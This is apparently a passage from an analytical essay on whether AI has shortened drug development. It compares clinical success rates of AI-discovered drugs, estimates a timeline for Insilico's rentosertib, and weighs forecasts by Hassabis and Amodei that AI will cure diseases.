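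Neither Isomorphic nor the press had reported a first dose by 5 December 2026. Companies sometimes announce a first dose weeks afterwards, so a trial could have begun without being reported. Some websites mistakenly list Insilico Medicine's compounds as Isomorphic drugs in trials, possibly because Insilico's code names begin with "ISM".

Isomorphic's delay occurred before clinical trials, since the company had not announced one. It spent part of its first years building new models and working on other companies' drugs, and it may have chosen unusually hard targets. It has not published when each programme started, so an outsider can't tell whether the chemistry, the animal tests or the company's own standards caused the delay.

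### Other dates, including one that held

Moderna and Merck are testing a cancer treatment called intismeran. Software picks out mutations in each patient's tumour, and Moderna makes a matching strand of mRNA, which patients receive along with Merck's existing drug Keytruda. In December 2023 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told AFP that the treatment could be on sale in some countries by 2025, but it was not. Moderna later told investors to expect results from the large melanoma trial in 2026, and they arrived on time. The trial met its goals of delaying the cancer's return and its spread.

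The forecast that came true was much easier to make, because the trial had already enrolled its patients and Moderna mostly had to estimate how soon enough of their cancers would return to allow a comparison. Bancel's earlier forecast also depended on regulators agreeing to approve the treatment before the large trial finished. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) consider the trial perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but point out that the AI makes decisions about individual patients and did not transform drug development as a whole.

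Exscientia, a British company, made the best-known early claim about speed. The company took a drug for obsessive compulsive disorder to the clinical stage in 12 months, according to Charles River's *AI in drug discovery*. When the trial was announced in January 2020, Exscientia's chief executive, Andrew Hopkins, said that AI could create all new drugs by the end of the decade, which is now four years away. The drug's Japanese developer dropped it after Phase I.

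Sceptics have set dates too. Santoro (2026), writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, expected the end of 2026 to bring the first real evidence on whether the AI boom produces medicines that work. Whether that came true depends on what counts as an AI drug. Intismeran counts if it is enough for AI to choose the target in each patient. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that succeeded in two Phase III trials in December 2025, might also count, since chemists found it using physics simulations and some machine learning. If AI must have both chosen the target and designed the molecule, the leading candidate only started Phase III in September 2026, and its results are years away.

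### Success rates, phase by phase

Phase I tests whether people can tolerate a drug, at what dose, and how quickly their bodies absorb and eliminate it. The participants are usually healthy volunteers, so the results are little evidence of whether the drug treats anything. Phase II gives the drug to patients and is the first serious test of whether it changes the disease. Developers often split this phase into a small early trial (IIa) and a larger one that compares doses (IIb). Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or the usual treatment in enough patients to confirm the benefit and detect rarer side effects.

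In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues, mostly at the Boston Consulting Group, published the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed Phase I, and 21 had succeeded. About ten had completed Phase II, and about four of those had succeeded.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a newer comparison from IQVIA, a company that collects data on drug development. IQVIA compared AI-enabled programmes at small and young drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type.

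| Phase | Jayatunga and colleagues (95% interval) | IQVIA, latest three years | FDA's figure for drugs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 21 of 24, or 88% (68–97%) | 75% | About 70% |
| II | About 4 of 10, or 40% (12–74%) | On par with similar companies | About a third |
| III | Too few to count | Too few to count | 25–30% |

The size of the Phase I advantage depends heavily on the success rate used for comparison. Santoro puts the historical rate at about half. If AI drugs succeeded at that rate, 21 or more successes in 24 would happen by luck about once in 7,000 times. At the FDA's 70%, it would happen about once in 24 times. The newer 75% is only slightly above the FDA's figure, and IQVIA's sample is small, though Roland calls the result a substantial advantage over comparable programmes.

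The Phase II figure is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. Even if AI drugs had a 60% chance of success, a remarkable improvement, four or fewer successes in ten would still happen about one time in six. No large improvement has appeared, but one can't be ruled out. Roland also points out, in AI's favour, that if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II, and IQVIA found no sign of that.

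Santoro reports that the Boston team expected these rates to roughly double a drug's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%, if the Phase III success rate did not change. The gain is smaller when calculated from the FDA's rates. Raising the Phase I rate from 70% to 88% would increase the number of drugs that complete Phase III from six or seven per hundred to eight. Doubling the Phase II rate instead would increase it to about 13.

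### Which drugs get counted

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to call a drug AI-discovered. Because the label attracts investors, they have more reason to use it for drugs that are doing well than for drugs they quietly drop. Counting just six unreported failures would lower Jayatunga and colleagues' Phase I success rate from 21 in 24 to 21 in 30, or 70%, the same as the FDA's figure. IQVIA tried to address this problem by checking that AI had really been involved in each programme, which left it with a smaller sample.

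"Success" can also mean different things. A drug usually counts as successful in Phase I if the company moves it to Phase II, and a start-up with one drug and anxious investors may move it on when a large company would have stopped. A start-up that runs out of money may also abandon a good drug. Trials still in progress are not counted, and slow trials may differ from those that finished early.

The choice of disease target also affects Phase I results. Roland reports that most programmes in IQVIA's comparison used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, while a smaller group used it to find the target. If other companies have already shown that blocking a protein is fairly safe, the next drug against it should do well in Phase I whoever designs it.

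### Why chemistry may improve before efficacy

A drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the idea behind it is wrong. A bad molecule breaks down too fast, damages the liver or sticks to the wrong proteins. Chemists have decades of measurements on these problems, which give AI plenty of training data, and a laboratory can check a new molecule for many of them within weeks. Phase I exposes many of the failures that remain. Santoro gives the example of Absci, a company that can design an antibody after testing fewer than a hundred candidates, whereas older methods required screening enormous libraries. This is a real reduction in *n*, the number of experiments, in the formula *n*(*d* + *e*).

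Phase II trials show whether blocking a particular protein helps patients, but only for one disease at a time and after years of work. A model trained on past results has few examples for each disease, and many of the failures have several possible explanations.

*AI in Drug R&D* (2026), an article by David Shaywitz in Timmerman Report, discusses a review of the field in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz co-wrote the review, as did Jack Scannell, known for Eroom's law, so the article is not an independent endorsement. The review modelled equal improvements at different points in drug development and found that better success around Phase II would help most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because good data exist for that task. Timmerman Report also notes that public databases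 already hold more than a million active binding molecules, while the number of marketed drugs is only in the thousands.

The review also points to low predictive validity, since a measurement in one type of cell at one dose may reveal little about a patient. Pooling such data makes the archive larger but not more predictive. Primack and Rychlewski report that the biotech writer Derek Lowe doubts anyone knows how to clean up the existing data for AI, or whether it can be done.

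AI could still improve drug efficacy. Human genetics has already helped companies choose better targets, and AI systems could find more of them in larger collections of patient data. But a gain in efficacy would show up later than a gain in chemistry, because companies would have to run Phase II trials first.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase III

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target of its drug rentosertib, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule, so the drug is a test of both abilities. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *AI Meets IPF*, the developers' own account, describes the drug's Phase IIa study as the first clinical trial of an AI-designed drug against a target that AI had identified. Researchers had long studied TNIK for other reasons, and the AI's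 contribution was to connect it with this disease.

Insilico announced the finished drug candidate in February 2021 and says developing it took about 18 months and $2.6 million, so the work would have started around August 2019. Santoro says this work usually takes four to six years. *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*, from the anonymous website Rentosertib Tracker, lists the later stages. Volunteers in New Zealand began taking the drug in November 2021, and a second Phase I trial followed in China. The Chinese Phase IIa trial ran from July 2023 to June 2024.

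That trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 centres and treated them for 12 weeks, according to Peking Union Medical College Hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. It mainly tested safety, and most patients tolerated the drug well. It also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar. Average forced vital capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 mg, the highest once-daily dose, and fell by 20 millilitres in those taking placebo.

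This result is encouraging but imprecise. Each of the four groups had fewer than 20 people, and the 95% intervals overlap (11 to 186 millilitres for the 60 mg group and −116 to 76 for placebo). According to GEN, patients on 60 mg once a day also reported a meaningful improvement in their cough, but patients who took the same daily amount as two 30 mg doses did not. That difference may have a pharmacological cause or may be due to chance, and a trial of 71 patients is too small to tell which.

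In late 2024, GEN reported that Insilico planned a pivotal trial, meaning one large enough to support approval. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that the first Phase III patient had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). According to GeneOnline, the company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, with the yearly decline in lung capacity as the main measure.

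*ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Phase III trial of Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant, another drug for the same disease, with about 1,255 patients in three equal groups. In October 2026 the company announced that the 60 mg dose had significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity over a year, while the 120 mg dose had missed statistical significance. If Insilico divides its 320 patients equally between drug and placebo, the uncertainty in its result will be about 1.6 times as large, so rentosertib will need a bigger effect to reach statistical significance.

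### How much time is left to save

These dates allow a rough estimate of when a patient outside a trial could first take rentosertib, if everything goes well. The Phase IIa trial enrolled about 0.4 patients per centre per month. At that rate, 47 centres would need about 17 months to enrol 320 people, and the last of them would then need a year of treatment. The estimate also assumes six months for analysis and paperwork and a year for review.

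| Stage | Dates | Months | Did AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | Aug 2019 – Feb 2021 | 18 | Yes, from a usual 48–72 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | Feb – Nov 2021 | 9 | No clear evidence |
| Phase I and preparation for Phase II | Nov 2021 – July 2023 | 20 | No clear evidence |
| Phase IIa | July 2023 – June 2024 | 11 | No clear evidence |
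| Gap before Phase III | June 2024 – Sept 2026 | 27 | No |
| Phase III (estimate) | Sept 2026 – Feb 2029 | 29 | Not known yet |
| Analysis and application (assumed) | Feb – Aug 2029 | 6 | Not known yet |
| Review (assumed) | Aug 2029 – Aug 2030 | 12 | Not known yet |
| Total | Aug 2019 – Aug 2030 | 132 | |

On this schedule, the first ordinary patient gets the drug in August 2030, eleven years after work began. If AI had found the target and designed the molecule instantly, the date would be February 2029, saving another 18 months and making the whole project 1.16 times faster.

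AI has already saved more time than that. If discovery had taken the usual four to six years, the same project would have taken 13.5 to 15.5 years, so Insilico's methods may have brought treatment forward by 2.5 to 4.5 years, which matters a lot to someone with a fatal lung disease. This estimate is uncertain because nobody has also developed rentosertib without AI, so it compares one company's best-known project with a rough industry average.

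The longest delay before Phase III was a 27-month gap when no patients took part in the main Chinese programme. During that time, Insilico published its results, met regulators and planned the next trial, while a smaller American Phase IIa trial was recruiting. Cutting the gap to six months would have saved 21 months, more than instant discovery would have saved. Better AI might help with documents and planning, but much of the wait depended on money and other people's decisions.

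The August 2030 date also assumes that the drug works. By the FDA's figures, only 25–30% of drugs that enter Phase III get through it. A forecaster could reasonably give rentosertib better odds because its Phase IIa result was promising, or worse odds because that trial was so small, but a forecast of around 90% that it will reach patients by the end of 2030 would be far too high.

### Is biology resisting, or is it too early?

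By late 2026, the same record supported two quite different interpretations. The Wall Street Journal's headline, *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026), gives the pessimistic one. Primack and Rychlewski report that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II. Recursion, one of the most prominent companies, stopped its lead AI-discovered programme in 2025 when early signs of a benefit did not last. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS failed to get past an early trial.

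Phase II success looks ordinary in both available comparisons, which is better evidence for this explanation than a few failures, since most drugs fail anyway. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase II to a slow toll booth, which faster cars don't speed up. He also cites the investor Bruce Booth, a self-described believer in AI for biology, who expects an abundance of new drug candidates to hurt the industry's productivity in the near term.

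The other explanation is that the results reflect old technology. Rentosertib took 58 months from the start of the project to the end of Phase IIa. At that pace, a drug begun when AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024 would reach the same point in March 2029. Every Phase II result in the 2024 analysis came from a drug that a company had started well before AlphaFold 3, with much weaker models. The results are decent evidence about the AI of 2018 or 2019, but they can't show how well a drug designed with 2026 models will work.

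This is a strong reply, but it can become an excuse. New models will always be too recent to have produced an approved drug, so someone who asks for more time after each release never has to admit failure. The reply also fits poorly with earlier promises. According to the review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, many AI enthusiasts had said that the timelines themselves would shrink.

The two explanations make different predictions. In *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, bearablylight points out that if AI drugs are merely stuck in the pipeline, many more should follow once the first ones get through. Phase I entries offer an earlier check. Rentosertib was first given to a person 27 months after the project began, so if newer models speed up discovery, unusually many drugs started in 2024 should already be entering Phase I. Their Phase II results, which will test efficacy,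 should start to arrive around 2029. If about a third of those drugs succeed, it will be hard to keep blaming old models.

Both explanations could be partly right. Today's methods may fail on biological problems that later methods will solve, as happened with protein structure after decades of slow progress. I would give more weight to the lack of time than most critics do, because so few relevant trials have finished. The Isomorphic delay doesn't fit either explanation neatly, since it happened before any patient's biology could have affected the outcome.

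### Forecasts of cures within a decade

Hassabis made the boldest forecast of this kind in April 2025, when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to cure all disease, perhaps within the next decade or so. Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten is similar in size, but it counts only from the arrival of "powerful AI". Robert Nelsen, a biotech investor, told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once it has more data on cells and populations, faster regulation and eventually quantum computing. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, speaks for many in the industry who hope for better drugs but are highly doubtful that AI will cure most diseases in ten years.

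Rentosertib is estimated to take eight years and nine months to get from its first human dose to approval. At that pace, a cure that patients can get by April 2035 had to enter human trials by July 2026, and cures for most diseases had not. For Hassabis's forecast to come true, trials would therefore have to be much shorter and drugs much better. The COVID-19 vaccines proved that trials can be shorter, but a trial still has to last long enough to establish that a chronic disease has not come back.

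The number of diseases is a further obstacle. Santoro writes that more than 650 treatments for rare diseases have reached American patients since Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, which is about 15 a year. There are more than 6,000 rare diseases, and most of those treatments are not cures. Optimists can answer that one method might treat many diseases. The Philadelphia baby's gene-editing drug is the best evidence for this, but it treated a liver disease, and the liver is one of the easiest organs to reach.

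Any of three results would be evidence against the optimists well before 2035: the Phase II success rate stays near a third for drugs begun since 2024, the FDA still approves about 50 new drugs a year in the early 2030s, or the time from first human dose to approval remains eight or nine years, even for drugs with large effects. A failure of rentosertib would be much weaker evidence, because most drugs that enter Phase III fail.

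Amodei's forecast is harder to score, since people may never agree on when powerful AI arrived. If the models of 2026 already qualify, the promised progress is due by 2036 at the latest, but anyone who thinks they fall short can keep postponing the deadline. Anyone who wants to score the forecast should record now which system would count as powerful AI.
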